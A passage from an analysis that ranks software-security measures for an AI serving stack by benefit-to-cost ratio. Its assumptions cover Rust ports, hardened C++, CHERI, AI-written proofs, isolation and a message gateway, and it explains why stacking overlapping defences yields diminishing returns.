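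The 99% figure for Rust is the cautious reading of Android's record. An older CISA post supports the assumption of no upkeep, on the grounds that code in a memory-safe language stays memory-safe without further work, though this isn't quite true of unsafe Rust.

The row for AI-written proofs uses OpenSSL's price of 44 cents a line. Its upkeep figure is based on monthly releases, each costing a tenth of the original price to prove again, and its 60% allows for code that fuzz tests don't reach. This row is a forecast because the stack's C++ is multithreaded. The row for the full proof uses the $276 a line estimated for repeating seL4 and generously assumes that the cost grows only in proportion to size.

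### The ranking under four sets of assumptions

Over three years, the formula gives these results. Each column after the second changes one assumption.

| Measure | Starting case | Proofs ten times cheaper | Memory attacks five times as frequent | Memory errors only 9% of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, ports and messages | 23 | 23 | 23 | 36 |
| Hardened C++ | 6.4 | 6.4 | 32 | 1.3 |
| CHERI servers | 2.3 | 2.3 | 11 | 0.5 |
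| Rust port | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| AI-written no-crash proofs | 1.8 | 18 | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| Verified cache manager | 1.7 | 17 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| SPARK firmware | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Safe GPU kernels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Full proof of the C++ | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Under 0.01 |

In the starting case, the four results between 1.7 and 2.3 are too close to rank, because a small change in any assumption would reorder them. CHERI's result drops to 0.3 if the slowdown is 8.8% instead of 0.8%. The gateway and a full proof differ by a factor of about a thousand, and a gap that large is much less likely to come from the choice of assumptions.

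Porting the Python to Rust as well would cost another $600,000. It would remove most deserialization flaws, but changing the message format does that for at most a twentieth of the price.

SPARK looks like poor value here because one operator pays the full cost. If a chipmaker paid once and 100 similar operators benefited, SPARK's result would rise from 0.5 to about 50.

The ranking changes most when proofs get cheaper. Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification has been "too expensive for almost everyone", but that Anthropic's research suggests this is changing. A tenfold fall in the price of proofs would put AI-written proofs and the verified cache manager ahead of hardened C++. The full proof would still lose money until its price fell to $6 a line.

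Upkeep has to become cheaper too. If the initial price of the no-crash proofs fell tenfold but upkeep costs stayed the same, their result would rise only from 1.8 to 2.2. Donaldson cites Amazon engineers who found that proofs for their authorization software became more brittle as the code grew, to the point of delaying releases. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one specialist's work with a fleet of AI agents and argues that the main questions about AI-written proofs are now what they cost, who can afford them and how to govern their reliability.

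Faster attackers make more measures worthwhile. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that attack is structurally easier than defence and that many industries are slow to install fixes. In the earlier example, when both sides became ten times faster, the chance that attackers find a flaw first rose about fivefold, from 9% to 43%. If every kind of attack became five times as frequent, all the results would rise fivefold and their order would stay the same. But AI tools may find memory errors more easily than logic errors, because memory errors often cause crashes. The table therefore raises only the frequency of memory attacks, which puts hardened C++ first and makes SPARK firmware and safe GPU kernels worth their cost.

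In the last column, total harm is still $1.4 million, but memory errors cause only 9% of it, which matches their share of vLLM's advisories. A Rust port, CHERI and no-crash proofs would then all cost more than they save. The verified cache manager moves up to second place because cache mix-ups aren't memory errors. An operator should therefore estimate which flaws would do the most harm before comparing the prices of Rust and proofs.

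### Why a second measure removes less

The results in the table can't be added up, because two measures may prevent the same attack. If the measures work independently, the share of attacks that gets past both is the product of the shares that get past each one.

```text
hardened C++ leaves              60%
no-crash proofs leave            40%
both together leave    0.6 × 0.4 = 24%
```

A Rust port on its own has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.0. After hardening, only $240,000 a year of harm from C++ memory errors remains, so the ratio falls to 1.2. After both hardening and no-crash proofs, it falls to about 0.5, and the port no longer pays for itself.

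Assuming independence is generous here, because bounds checks and no-crash proofs both stop out-of-bounds accesses. The 40% of attacks that hardening prevents may lie entirely within the 60% that the proofs prevent. Together they would then leave 40% of attacks rather than 24%, and hardening would add only protection for code without proofs. The port's result would be about 0.8, still below 1.

Isolation combines better with the other measures because it reduces the harm from each attack instead of the number of attacks. Suppose an operator spends $550,000 on 2,000 lines of verified code to keep the weights apart from the web front end, and this halves the harm from memory errors and unsafe deserialization. Isolation alone would have a result of 2.7. If the operator has already adopted the gateway, message changes and hardened C++, less harm is left to halve, but the result is still about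 1.5.
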